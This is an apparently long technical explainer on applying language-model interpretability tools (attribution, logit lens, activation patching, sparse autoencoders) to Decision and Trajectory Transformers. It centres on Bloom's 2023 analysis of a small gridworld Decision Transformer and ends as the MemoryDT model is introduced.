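# Circuit analysis of transformers trained on sequences of returns, states and actions

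## Behaviour as a token sequence, and the tools made for text

Circuit analysis is the attempt to explain a neural network's output by finding the internal parts that computed it and the connections between them. Researchers built most of its methods for language models, which are transformers trained to predict the next word of a text. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which don't have to be words, and represents each one as a vector. It then passes information between positions through a mechanism called attention and produces a new vector at every position, from which an output map can make a prediction.

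Since 2021 researchers have also trained transformers on step-by-step records of what an agent observed, what it did and how much reward it got. Any transformer trained on sequences of states, actions and returns, rewards or feedback is a trajectory model. Such a model can play a video game or steer a simulated robot. It has the same kinds of layers as a language model, so the tools made for text might work on it unchanged. Whether they do depends on how the model turns behaviour into tokens. Two papers from June 2021 did this in quite different ways.

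Both papers address offline reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of an environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over an episode. An agent usually learns by trying actions, but in the offline setting it can learn only from recorded data. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes an analyst who receives a fixed log of past decisions, cannot change how they were made, and must still choose a decision rule with high value. Standard methods estimate how much reward will follow each action, using a recursion that defines the value of one state through the value of the next. These estimates easily go wrong offline, because the estimate for an action that rarely occurs in the log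 may be far too high and no new trial will correct it. A trajectory model avoids the recursion and learns the recorded sequences directly, much as a language model learns text.

### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, start by relabelling the log. For each step they compute the return-to-go, which is the reward still to come in that episode:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

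Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$ and $T$ is the last step. The training sequence then consists of triples:

$$(\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat R_T, s_T, a_T)$$

The return comes before the state, and the state before the action, so that the network, which can use only earlier tokens, can use both when it outputs the action.

A language model looks each word up in a single table of vectors. The Decision Transformer has no such table. It has a separate embedding map for each token type, that is, for each of the three things a position can hold:

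$$x_{R_t} = W_R \hat R_t + b_R + e_t, \qquad x_{s_t} = f_s(s_t) + e_t, \qquad x_{a_t} = f_a(a_t) + e_t$$

The map $f_s$ is a linear layer when the state is a list of numbers and a convolutional network when it is an image; $f_a$ is the corresponding map for actions. A return is one number, so $W_R$ is one vector, and before normalisation the returns 3 and 2 enter the network as multiples of that vector plus a constant. The term $e_t$ is the timestep embedding, a learned vector for the step number. All three tokens of a step receive the same embedding, so it does not distinguish a return from a state.

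The break with text is easiest to see in code. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.modules.models.decision_transformer* implements a later variant, the Online Decision Transformer, around the standard code for the language model GPT-2. It sets the vocabulary size to 1 and passes in ready-made vectors where GPT-2 would expect word indices. (This variant has no timestep embedding and relies on GPT-2's own position codes, one per token, so the name "Decision Transformer" does not settle how a given model represents time.)

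After the embedding, a causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The final vector at the current state token, the decision position, then goes to the action head, an output map that produces one score for each possible action, or a list of numbers if the action is continuous. Chen and colleagues compute the loss on actions only, with cross-entropy for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones, and they report that predicting states and returns as well did not improve performance. Two positions in every three therefore have no training target. Some implementations attach extra heads for the next state and the next return, but the original objective does not train them.

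The networks are tiny compared with a modern language model. Chen and colleagues used six layers with eight attention heads each for Atari video games, and three layers with one head each for simulated robots. Both networks used vectors of 128 numbers. The network takes only the last $K$ steps of a long episode as input, which is $3K$ tokens.

In a three-step gridworld episode, an agent might move forward, turn left and move forward again, for rewards of 1, 0 and 2. The return-to-go is then 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 at step one, 0 + 2 = 2 at step two, and 2 at step three. Each step is recorded as a return-to-go, a state and an action, so the episode becomes nine tokens.

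| Position | Token | Content | Timestep embedding | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\hat R_1$ | 3 | $e_1$ | none |
| 2 | $s_1$ | first view of the grid | $e_1$ | forward |
| 3 | $a_1$ | forward | $e_1$ | none |
| 4 | $\hat R_2$ | 2 | $e_2$ | none |
| 5 | $s_2$ | second view | $e_2$ | turn left |
| 6 | $a_2$ | turn left | $e_2$ | none |
| 7 | $\hat R_3$ | 2 | $e_3$ | none |
| 8 | $s_3$ | third view | $e_3$ | forward |
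| 9 | $a_3$ | forward | $e_3$ | none |

At position 5, for instance, the network can use the return 3, the first view, "forward", the return 2 and the second view, and it is trained to predict "turn left". That action is the token at position 6, which the causal mask prevents the network from using at position 5.

At run time there is no finished episode from which to compute a return, so the user has to choose the first one. Suppose the user asks for 3. The network receives that number and the first state and outputs an action; the environment returns a reward; and the program around the network subtracts the reward from the target:

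$$\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - r_t$$

If the first action earns 1, the second return token is 2, as in the record. If it earns nothing, the token stays at 3. During training, the return token records the reward that the rest of the episode earned, but at run time it is a request that may be impossible to meet in the environment.

The same weights thus yield different behaviour for different requested returns. On the paper's project page, Chen and colleagues describe the model as a wide distribution of policies, and their plot of achieved against requested return shows that the two match reasonably well. In the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, the model obtained returns above those in its dataset. The requested return is also useful for studying the network's internals, because researchers can change that one number and leave the state as it was.

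### The Trajectory Transformer

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) stayed much closer to text. Its Trajectory Transformer sorts every number in the record into a bin and treats each bin as a word. A state of $N$ numbers becomes $N$ tokens, followed by $M$ tokens for an action of $M$ numbers, one for the reward, and one for the reward still to come, which is used in planning and discounted so that later rewards count for less. If the state in the gridworld episode were two coordinates and the action one number, each step would take five tokens, and the whole episode would take fifteen, compared with nine for the Decision Transformer. Real tasks take many more tokens per step, such as 25 in the default configuration of Hugging Face's *Trajectory Transformer*, which has 17 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions.

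Janner and colleagues divided each dimension into 100 bins, using either bins of equal width or bins that each held an equal share of the data. On one simulated-robot dataset (HalfCheetah, with medium and expert play mixed), the model scored 95.0 with equal-share bins and 40.8 with equal-width bins. They attributed the gap to the large range of velocities, which made the equal-width bins too coarse to reproduce the expert's movements.

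The training objective is that of an ordinary language model. With $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ for the binned tokens in order, the model maximises

$$\sum_i \log P(z_i \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{i-1})$$

over all of them, states and rewards included. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) singles this out as a main difference between the two designs: the Trajectory Transformer learns to predict everything in the record, the Decision Transformer only the actions.

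The appendix to Janner and colleagues' paper describes a model with different input and output vocabularies, which matters for circuit analysis. With $V$ bins per dimension, the input vocabulary has $V \times (N+M+2)$ entries, so bin 40 of a joint angle and bin 40 of the reward have different vectors. The output layer has only $V$ scores. The meaning of score 40 depends on the model's position in the step, because the preceding token determines which quantity comes next. With Hugging Face's default sizes, the formula gives 2,500 input vectors and 100 output scores.

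The two models also choose actions differently. A Decision Transformer outputs an action directly, while the Trajectory Transformer generates many possible continuations and keeps the best by beam search, a procedure borrowed from text generation that extends a fixed number of candidate sequences in parallel. In the offline setting, it ranks candidates by predicted reward so far plus predicted reward-to-go. The paper's default settings keep 256 candidates and look 15 transitions ahead. The final action therefore depends on many passes through the network and on a ranking step outside it, so a full account of any single pass would only partly explain the choice of action.

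The Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer performed similarly on the standard robot benchmarks. Janner and colleagues list average normalised scores of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer and 78.9 for the Trajectory Transformer with equal-share bins, against 47.7 for plain imitation of the logged data. The Decision Transformer did worse in mazes with a reward only at the goal, scoring 59.2 in the smallest maze and 0.0 on all four datasets from larger ones. The maze data contains few complete demonstrations, so a good policy has to join pieces of separate recorded runs, which the field calls stitching. The Trajectory Transformer averaged 84.0 in the mazes, but it used a separately trained value function, so the result is not evidence that sequence modelling alone can stitch. Chen and colleagues had reported successful stitching in a simpler case, where a model trained on random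 walks found shortest paths on a fixed graph. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless calls trajectory stitching the central limitation of the approach. Until someone finds evidence of planning inside a Decision Transformer, it seems safer to expect return-conditioned imitation.

### The tools, as built for language models

Nearly all of the tools rest on the fact that transformer layers add to their input and do not overwrite it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built a method on this, working with very small language models that had at most two layers and no MLPs. At each position $i$ there is a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding $x_i^0$, and every component adds its output to it:

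$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Big( \sum_h a_i^{\ell,h} + m_i^{\ell} \Big)$$

The $a$ terms come from attention heads, the $m$ terms from MLPs, and $L$ is the number of layers. Researchers use this sum to split a language model's prediction into separate contributions. The formulas here leave out the normalisation before each component, which in practice means holding a scaling factor fixed.

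An attention head moves information from one position to another, and Elhage and colleagues split its work into two circuits:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j \left( \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}} \right)$$

The query-key circuit, $W_{QK}$, scores how well positions $i$ and $j$ match, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one. Here $d$ is the width of the head's query vectors. The output-value circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head adds at $i$ for each position it attends to. In language models, separating the two circuits helped explain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the output score of the word that followed it.

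The MLP is a small feed-forward network that acts on each position by itself:

$$m_i = W_{out}\, \sigma(W_{in}\, x_i + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

where $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. One line of research on language models has looked in the MLPs for the recall of facts, such as the city in which a monument stands.

Because the residual stream is a sum and the output map is linear, the score of any output is a sum too. Direct logit attribution computes its parts. A logit is the raw score of an output before the model converts scores into probabilities. With $u_v$ for the output vector of word $v$, and $c$ running over the embedding and every head and MLP at that position,

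$$\mathrm{logit}(v) = u_v^\top x^L = \sum_c u_v^\top c$$

up to a constant. Researchers usually apply this to the difference between two candidate words, asking which heads favour "Mary" over "John" as the end of a sentence. In a Decision Transformer the corresponding difference between two actions is a preference direction, which *Decision Transformer Interpretability* put to use in 2023.

The logit lens applies the output map before the last layer has run:

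$$\mathrm{lens}_\ell(x_i) = W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(x_i^\ell)$$

Here $W_U$ stacks all the output vectors $u_v$. With a language model, this gives a list of likely next words after each layer, which shows how the prediction settles. The lens can fail even on text. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it failed to produce plausible predictions for the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper also warns that a model may represent the same feature differently at different depths. An output map fitted to the last layer can then decode an earlier one incorrectly.

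Attribution and the lens both read activations without changing them. Activation patching changes them. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The first takes a clean prompt, say "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second takes a corrupted prompt with the Colosseum in place of the tower. The third repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the stored clean one. If the model now leans back towards "Paris", that component carried relevant information. With $LD$ for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect is

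$$\frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupted}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupted}}$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the clean preference completely. The same ratio computed on action scores is the restored logit difference, the share of the gap in action preference between two runs that a patch or edit reproduces.

Results can depend heavily on how the input is corrupted. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the subject for a similar one with adding random noise to its embedding. Noise made the apparent site of factual recall stand out two to five times more strongly. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur in ordinary use, and they recommend swaps, with the logit difference as the measure. Swapping requires a supply of similar tokens, and language has plenty of them.

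Overwriting a component changes everything downstream of it, so the result does not say which connection mattered. Path patching tests one connection. To test whether component $A$ affects a later component $B$ directly, one changes only $A$'s contribution to $B$'s input:

$$\tilde{x}_B = x_B^{corrupted} + \left( a_A^{clean} - a_A^{corrupted} \right)$$

All other routes out of $A$ keep their corrupted values. Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. Swaps scored by the logit difference detected only one of the three heads known to copy that name to the output. Zhang and Nanda concluded that recovering the full circuit required both path patching and a good deal of manual inspection.

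The last tool looks for units of meaning that do not line up with any one head or neuron. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_k f_k(x)\, d_k, \qquad f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc})$$

Each dictionary entry, with its direction $d_k$ and its strength $f_k$, is called a latent. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many latents active at once. In language models, researchers find out what a latent stands for by reading the passages on which it is most active.

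### What the tools take for granted

The residual stream is additive in a trajectory model, as in a language model, and the algebra of attention heads also carries over. The difficulties arise at the input and output, where a language model has words. The logit lens gives a readable answer at any position in a text because training fits one output map to all positions. In a Decision Transformer, training fits the action head only to state tokens. Words also come from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a return can be any number and an image of a room has no vocabulary entry for a researcher to look up.

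In principle, the Trajectory Transformer is the easier case because it has discrete tokens and a target for each one. But its bins differ from words. Bins 40 and 41 of a velocity mean nearly the same thing, and interpreting a score requires knowing which dimension is being predicted. The table compares both designs, as described in the 2021 papers, against the four assumptions.

| What the text tools assume | Decision Transformer | Trajectory Transformer |
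|---|---|---|
| One vocabulary for input and output | No vocabulary; a separate embedding map for returns, states and actions, and an output map for actions only | $V \times (N+M+2)$ input entries, but $V$ output scores whose meaning depends on position |
| Discrete tokens | Returns are real numbers; states are vectors or images; actions may be discrete or continuous | Yes, after binning, though neighbouring bins stand for neighbouring values |
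| A prediction at every position | Only at state tokens | Yes, of a different quantity at each position within a step |
| One position code per token | One timestep embedding for the three tokens of a step | Yes |

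## February 2023: attributing action scores in a one-layer model

In February 2023 Joseph Bloom published *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, a forum post that tries to explain how one Decision Transformer steers around obstacles. He trained a model so small and so nearly linear that direct logit attribution works on it much as it does on toy language models. Bloom also built an app that let him play through the model's task by hand while watching its activations, but his analysis relied on existing methods for language models.

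The task is a gridworld called Dynamic Obstacles. An agent in a small walled room has to reach a green square in the corner, and it can go forward, turn left or turn right. Blue balls move around the room at random. Walking into a ball or a wall ends the episode with a reward of −1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of up to 1, which is lower the longer the agent takes. An episode that lasts 300 steps ends with a reward of 0. The agent sees a 7-by-7 patch of squares in front of it. Three integers describe each square (its object, its colour and whether a door there is open or locked), so one state is a list of 147 numbers.

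Bloom trained an agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of learning by trial and error, and used the episodes it produced during training as the transformer's training data. These episodes include both failures and successes. The agent receives a reward only at the end of an episode, so the return-to-go is the same at every step.

Bloom tried networks with up to two layers, widths of 32 to 128, two or four heads, and contexts of one, three or nine timesteps. The network that most reliably played well had one layer, two heads, a width of 128 and a context of one timestep. The only input tokens that matter are therefore the return and the current state, and the network has no memory of earlier steps.

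The requested return does change the model's behavior. At a requested return of −1, it walks into obstacles but stays out of the goal. At 0 it avoids both, and at 0.9 it avoids obstacles and enters the goal. It keeps away from walls in all three cases, although hitting one would be an easy way to earn −1. Bloom ran 500 simulated episodes for each requested return and found that the average result roughly matched the request near −1, 0 and 1, but matched poorly in between. A request for 0.3 tends to produce about 0.8, which Bloom attributes to returns near 0.8 being far more common in the training data.

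### Making the contributions add up

Chen and colleagues had applied LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread, after each embedding. Bloom removed LayerNorm throughout the network, along with the tanh functions that the original code applied to the embeddings. Without them, a return of 0.9 enters the network as 0.9 times one learned vector (plus constants), and the input to the action head is a plain sum.

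That makes attribution exact, but the model no longer has the published architecture. Bloom also adjusted the training to make the model easier to interpret. He kept training long after the loss had stopped falling, so that weight decay, which shrinks the weights, would favour a general solution over a memorised one. He reports some evidence that the model performed well long before it became interpretable. A Decision Transformer trained normally, and stopped when its score levelled off, might be much harder to interpret.

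With one layer, the final vector at the decision position is

$$x_s^{final} = f_s(s) + e_t + a^0 + a^1 + m$$

where $f_s(s)$ is the state embedding, $e_t$ the timestep embedding, $a^0$ and $a^1$ the outputs of the two heads, and $m$ the output of the MLP. The return has no term of its own. It occupies a different position, and its influence on the action is hidden inside $a^0$, $a^1$ and $m$.

As in a language model, each component adds its dot product with an output vector, here the action head's vector $u_k$ for action $k$, to the score $z_k$. But one action's score means little by itself, because softmax turns scores into probabilities by comparing them:

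$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}}$$

Adding the same number to every action's score does not change the model's behaviour. A head that added 5 to the scores for forward, left and right would therefore get a large attribution for forward despite having no effect on behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) makes the same point about language models, where only differences between logits matter.

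Bloom therefore worked with a preference direction, $p = u_{forward} - u_{right}$. A component $c$ contributes $p^\top c$, and the contributions sum to the difference between the two scores, which is also the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln \frac{P(forward)}{P(right)} = p^\top f_s(s) + p^\top e_t + p^\top a^0 + p^\top a^1 + p^\top m + \text{constant}$$

The difference between two actions' scores leaves out the third action. Suppose all three actions have equal scores, and a component then adds 2 to the score for left. Its contribution to the forward/right difference is 0, yet the probability of forward falls from 0.33 to 0.11. A full description of three actions needs two such differences, and $k$ actions need $k-1$. Bloom accepted this loss because the scores for left and right rose and fell together in this model. They did so because of the task, in which the agent turns either way mostly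 to avoid going forward. With more actions, one could replace $u_{right}$ with the average of all the action vectors, which keeps the sum exact and includes every alternative.

### The square ahead of the agent

The state embedding is linear, so each of the 147 inputs has its own vector, and the dot product of that vector with $p$ is the input's direct weight on forward/right. For the square directly ahead, the object input has a weight of 0.27 and the colour input −0.742. The third input is always zero in this game, and weight decay shrank its weights to almost nothing. Multiplying the two remaining weights by Minigrid's integer codes gives what each kind of square adds:

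| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Contribution to forward/right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.27 × 2 − 0.742 × 5 = −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.27 × 6 − 0.742 × 2 = 0.136 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 0.27 × 8 − 0.742 × 1 = 1.42 |

A wall greatly lowers the score for going forward, and the goal moderately raises it. An obstacle kills the agent just as surely as a wall, but it raises the score very slightly instead of lowering it.

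The cause lies partly in the codes. Minigrid's numbers are arbitrary labels, but a linear embedding treats them as amounts, so in the object channel an obstacle is three quarters of a goal. Two weights have to serve four kinds of square. Solving the equations for wall, obstacle and goal shows how tight the constraint is:

$$\text{obstacle} = \tfrac{5}{19}\,\text{wall} + \tfrac{13}{19}\,\text{goal}$$

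This holds for any pair of weights. An attractive goal raises the obstacle's value. An early version of the model had the reverse problem and avoided both obstacles and the goal. Bloom fixed this by sampling the last steps of episodes more often in training.

Bloom writes that the encoding is directly why the model avoids walls more strongly than obstacles, but the algebra supports only a weaker claim. With the same object weight and a colour weight of −1.5, an obstacle would add −1.38 and the goal 0.66, so the codes permit a state embedding that discourages obstacles and favours the goal, although training produced different weights.

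A better reason why obstacle avoidance has to come from somewhere else in the network is that the model avoids obstacles at returns of 0 and 0.9 but not at −1, while the state embedding is the same at all three. Only the attention heads can bring the return to the decision position, so any behaviour that depends on the return must involve a head, or the MLP acting on a head's output. The model avoids walls at every return, so avoiding them doesn't require information about the return.

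One-hot encoding removes the constraint by giving each possible object, colour and door state its own input, which is 1 if present and 0 otherwise. An obstacle can then have any weight. In his next post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom switched to 20 such inputs per square, or 980 for the whole view, for a deeper model called MemoryDT. He also told a commenter on the first post that he had repeated the obstacle study with a less awkward encoding and found mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret, though he gave no figures. If the comparison holds up, the integer codes made the embedding harder to read but did not determine how computation is divided within the model.

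The table covers one of 49 squares. Many other squares also have weights on forward/right, some of them large. The contents of the squares are correlated because walls stand next to walls and the goal is always green and in the same corner. A network can recognise a situation from any of these signs, and Bloom says this is partly why some details of the model remained unclear to him. For example, the state embedding pushes strongly towards forward over right when there is a wall to the agent's left. The PPO agent had probably succeeded by going round the room clockwise, and its episodes then dominated the training data.

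### Removing one component at a time

Attribution gives a component's direct effect on the scores. Bloom also tested how the model depends on each component by replacing the component's output with its average (mean ablation) and looking at how the action probabilities changed. Replacing the output with zero gave similar results.

| Component removed | Situation | Requested return | Probability of forward, before and after |
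|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | Facing the goal from above | −1 | about 0, then 0.48 |
| Head 1 | Facing an obstacle | 0.9 | about 0, then 0.90 |
| MLP | Facing the goal from the left | −1 | about 0, then 0.88 |

(The caption for the MLP case calls the square an obstacle. The text calls it the goal, which also fits the rest of the post, since the model does not avoid obstacles at −1.)

Head 0 keeps the agent out of the goal when the requested return is low and the agent comes from above. When the agent comes from the left, the MLP keeps it out instead. Head 1 keeps the agent from hitting obstacles when the requested return is 0 or more. Head 0 doesn't draw the agent into the goal at high returns, and head 1 doesn't steer it into obstacles at a return of −1.

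Ablating either head 0 or head 1 also weakened the MLP's own contribution against forward. So the MLP amplifies the heads' effect, and a head's total effect is larger than the direct contribution $p^\top a^h$ that the attributions measure.

Probabilities can exaggerate or hide the size of a change in the action scores. With head 0 removed, the probabilities were 0.48 for forward, 0.28 for left and 0.24 for right. Forward was then only twice as likely as right, a score difference of 0.69. Removing head 0 therefore took away a strong suppression of forward and left a mild preference for it. Removing head 1 had a clearer effect, making forward nine times as likely as the two turns combined.

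One commenter wrote that the "ablations seems surprisingly clear-cut". They already believed that reinforcement learning produces behaviours that particular contexts switch on, but had not expected such strong localisation. Bloom replied that he hadn't expected it either and saw no strong reason for it to carry over to larger models. He said he would look into it more precisely if it turned up again with a harder task and a longer context. The model also had only two heads and one MLP, so there were very few places where three behaviours could be located.

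Each ablation in the post is a single example, with no average over many positions and no check that other behaviours survived. Bloom called his results a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports both an average and a control for a different kind of model, a transformer that places digits in a grid with rules for rows, columns and boxes. Direct logit attribution suggested that certain heads suppress digits already present in their part of the grid. Mean ablation of one such head, which covers columns 4 to 6, raised scores by an average of 1.43 for the illegal placements it was supposed to block, while scores for control placements changed by −0.17, indicating that the effect is specific to that head's part of the grid.

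### How head 1 stops the agent

Bloom examined one behaviour in more detail. When the agent faces an obstacle and the requested return is high, head 1 at the state position can attend to the return token or to the state token itself. Its query-key circuit determines how attention is divided between the two tokens, and its output-value circuit determines what attending to each one adds to the action scores.

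In the query-key circuit, the object and colour inputs for the square ahead have weights of −0.244 and −0.217 on attention to the return, so anything solid ahead of the agent shifts attention from the return to the state. In the output-value circuit, the same two inputs have weights of −0.864 and 0.168 on the score for forward, so attending to the state lowers that score, most of all when the object code is high. According to Bloom, an object ahead makes the head attend to the state and so lower the score for forward, and the MLP then strengthens this effect until it outweighs the state embedding.

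Multiplying these weights by the integer codes, as for the embedding, tests how much the account explains:

| Square ahead | Effect on attention to the return | Effect on the forward score from attending to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Wall | −1.57 | −0.89 |
| Obstacle | −1.90 | −4.85 |
| Goal | −2.17 | −6.74 |

The figures in the last column apply in full only if the head gives all its attention to the state. They separate obstacles from empty floor very well and explain why the model relies on the state embedding for walls. But they also imply that head 1 should hold the agent back from the goal even more strongly than from a ball, yet at a return of 0.9 the agent enters the goal. The state embedding favours the goal over an obstacle by 1.28, while the head at full attention favours the obstacle by 1.90, so the embedding could cancel the difference only if the head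 gave the state no more than about two thirds of its attention. Other squares in the view, or the MLP, may explain why the agent enters the goal. Bloom notes that the circuit responds to the goal as well as to obstacles but does not say how the model tells them apart.

The account also has to explain why the braking stops at a return of −1. The linear return embedding suggests an answer that Bloom doesn't spell out. Head 1's attention score for the return token is

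$$\frac{x_s^\top W_{QK}\,(W_R \hat R + b_R + e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

and the part that involves the return is proportional to $\hat R$. If the query-key weights above describe that part, they change sign when the return does. At −1, an object ahead would draw attention towards the return and away from the state, and the brake would weaken, as the behaviour requires. At 0 this part vanishes, yet the model still avoids obstacles, so some other term must be keeping enough attention on the state.

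One step in Bloom's argument needs more evidence than he gives. He computed the dot product of the return embedding with the forward/right direction and got about 1.13 (with right/left it was only −0.16). From this he inferred that the return, if a head moved it to the state position, would favour going forward, and therefore that looking away from the return is itself a second brake. But the action head never reads the return token's own vector. The return reaches the decision position through a head, which multiplies it by that head's output-value matrix on the way:

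$$\text{direct effect through head } h = A^h_{sR}\; p^\top W^h_{OV} W_R\, \hat R$$

Here $A^h_{sR}$ is the attention from the state position to the return. The figure of 1.13 is $p^\top W_R$, which omits $W^h_{OV}$. If $W^h_{OV}$ left vectors unchanged, this figure would match the head's direct effect up to the attention weight. If it reversed them, a high return would discourage going forward, and if it turned them at right angles to $p$, the return would have no direct effect through that head. The dot product can't distinguish these cases, but computing $p^\top W^h_{OV} W_R$ for both heads would, using only weights that Bloom already had. Until someone does this, the published weights support the first brake, but the second is a conjecture.

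The state and timestep embeddings don't have this problem, since the network adds them at the decision position and the action head reads them directly. Bloom found that the timestep embedding's contribution towards forward rose only slightly as the episode went on, and he was unsure whether this meant anything.

### When LayerNorm stays in

Most trajectory models keep their LayerNorm, as Bloom's own MemoryDT did three months later, although he wrote of it, "I wish I didn't need GeLU or LayerNorm". Just before the action head, LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. The subtraction is linear, but the division complicates the attribution because $\sigma$ depends on all the components together.

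The usual remedy is to run the model once, record $\sigma$, and treat it as a constant. A component's contribution is then

$$\frac{p^\top \big(\gamma \odot (c - \bar c)\big)}{\sigma}$$

with $\bar c$ the mean of the component's own entries and $\gamma$ LayerNorm's learned scale for each entry. These contributions still add up to the actual preference. They no longer predict what would happen if the component were missing, because $\sigma$ would then be different. Take a final vector (3, 4) made of two components, (3, 0) and (0, 4), and let $p$ be (1, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, divide by the root mean square and leave out the mean. The preference is 3/3.54, or 0.85, and the attribution gives all of it to the first component. Yet removing the second one, with its attribution of zero, raises the preference to 3/2.12, or 1.41.

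The error can be large in practice. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the two quantities for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages of text. Attribution with a recorded scale missed the true direct effect by 49% on average. They then replaced the LayerNorms one at a time with fixed linear scalings, fine-tuning the model to recover, and the error fell to zero.

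In a trajectory model, how much LayerNorm distorts the attribution depends on what is being compared. Within one decision, every contribution is divided by the same $\sigma$, so signs and proportions are unaffected. Comparisons between decisions are less reliable because $\sigma$ can change. If a researcher changes the return from 0.9 to −1 and a head's contribution halves, the head's output may have changed or $\sigma$ may have doubled. If the model also had a LayerNorm after the embeddings, the table for the square ahead could not list a fixed −3.17 for a wall, because the wall's effect would depend on everything else in view.

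Ablations also become harder to interpret. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that, on the tokens where a head matters most, changes in the final LayerNorm scale make up for around 30% of the direct effect lost by ablating it. Bloom's model had no such compensation, which may partly explain why his ablation results were so clean.

Removing LayerNorm after training, as Baroni and colleagues did, could in principle give a standard Decision Transformer the exact sums that Bloom got by design. Removing it from GPT-2 models raised their loss on filtered text by only about 0.1 at most, but it made them overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over possible words, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and three neurons that had regulated the model's confidence through LayerNorm no longer had any effect. An agent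 that samples its actions from such probabilities would explore less and might behave differently from the original model.

### When there are no action scores

A Decision Transformer for a simulated robot outputs a list of numbers, one for each joint, and has no softmax. In the version that Chen and colleagues describe, a linear layer maps the final vector to the action, so each number is again a sum of contributions:

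$$\hat a_k = \sum_c w_k^\top c + b_k$$

where $w_k$ is the output vector for joint $k$ and $c$ runs over the components. A constant shift now changes what the robot does, so a single output is meaningful and there is no need to subtract one action from another. The contributions come in the units of the action itself. What is missing is a natural point of comparison. "Head 1 adds 0.3 to the knee" is informative only against some baseline, such as the head's average output or its output under a different requested return.

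Many implementations complicate attribution by applying a tanh to the predicted action, which squeezes every output into the range from −1 to 1. Hugging Face's Decision Transformer does this by default, according to the *Transformers documentation*. The contributions add up exactly only before the tanh. A contribution of 0.5 moves the action by 0.46 if the other contributions sum to 0, but by only 0.02 if they sum to 2. When the action for a joint is near −1 or 1, a head can therefore have a large attribution but hardly any effect on the movement, so attributions need to be accompanied by ablations that measure the change in the final action.

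These formulas follow from the architecture, but nobody seems to have tested them on a return-conditioned model with experiments comparable to Bloom's ablations. The nearest experiments are on vision-language-action models, large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fits linear regressions from internal activations to continuous quantities such as the robot's state and actions, and finds that small targeted changes to the activations shift the outputs smoothly. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) studies policies that begin from a random action and refine it in steps. It passes intermediate activations through each model's own output operations to get a provisional action, and compares different instructions while holding the images, the robot's state and the random starting point fixed.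 Both papers measure changes in the action itself rather than in logits. Neither technique divides the action among heads and MLPs, which is the part of Bloom's method that an experiment on a continuous Decision Transformer would test.

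## May 2023: reading the intermediate layers of a deeper model

Bloom's first model had only one layer, so there was little to learn about the order of its computations. In May 2023, he described MemoryDT, a three-layer Decision Transformer trained on a task that requires memory, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*. Its depth and task make it possible to study at what depth it selects an action. The logit lens is the usual tool for studying this question in language models.

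### MemoryDT and its task

In the Minigrid Memory task, an agent starts at one end of a corridor beside a key or a ball, which serves as the instruction. At the far end the agent can turn left or right, with a key on one side and a ball on the other, and it earns a reward for reaching the object that matches the instruction. The episode ends with no reward if the agent reaches the wrong object or runs out of time. Only the instruction and the arrangement of the two targets vary, so the task has four versions.

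The best route is four steps forward, a turn, and one more step. On that route the agent sees the instruction only in its first observation, so it can't choose the turn from the view at the end of the corridor alone. A follow-up post from October 2023, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, describes the rule as an exclusive or. Changing the instruction or swapping the targets reverses the correct turn, but doing both leaves it unchanged.

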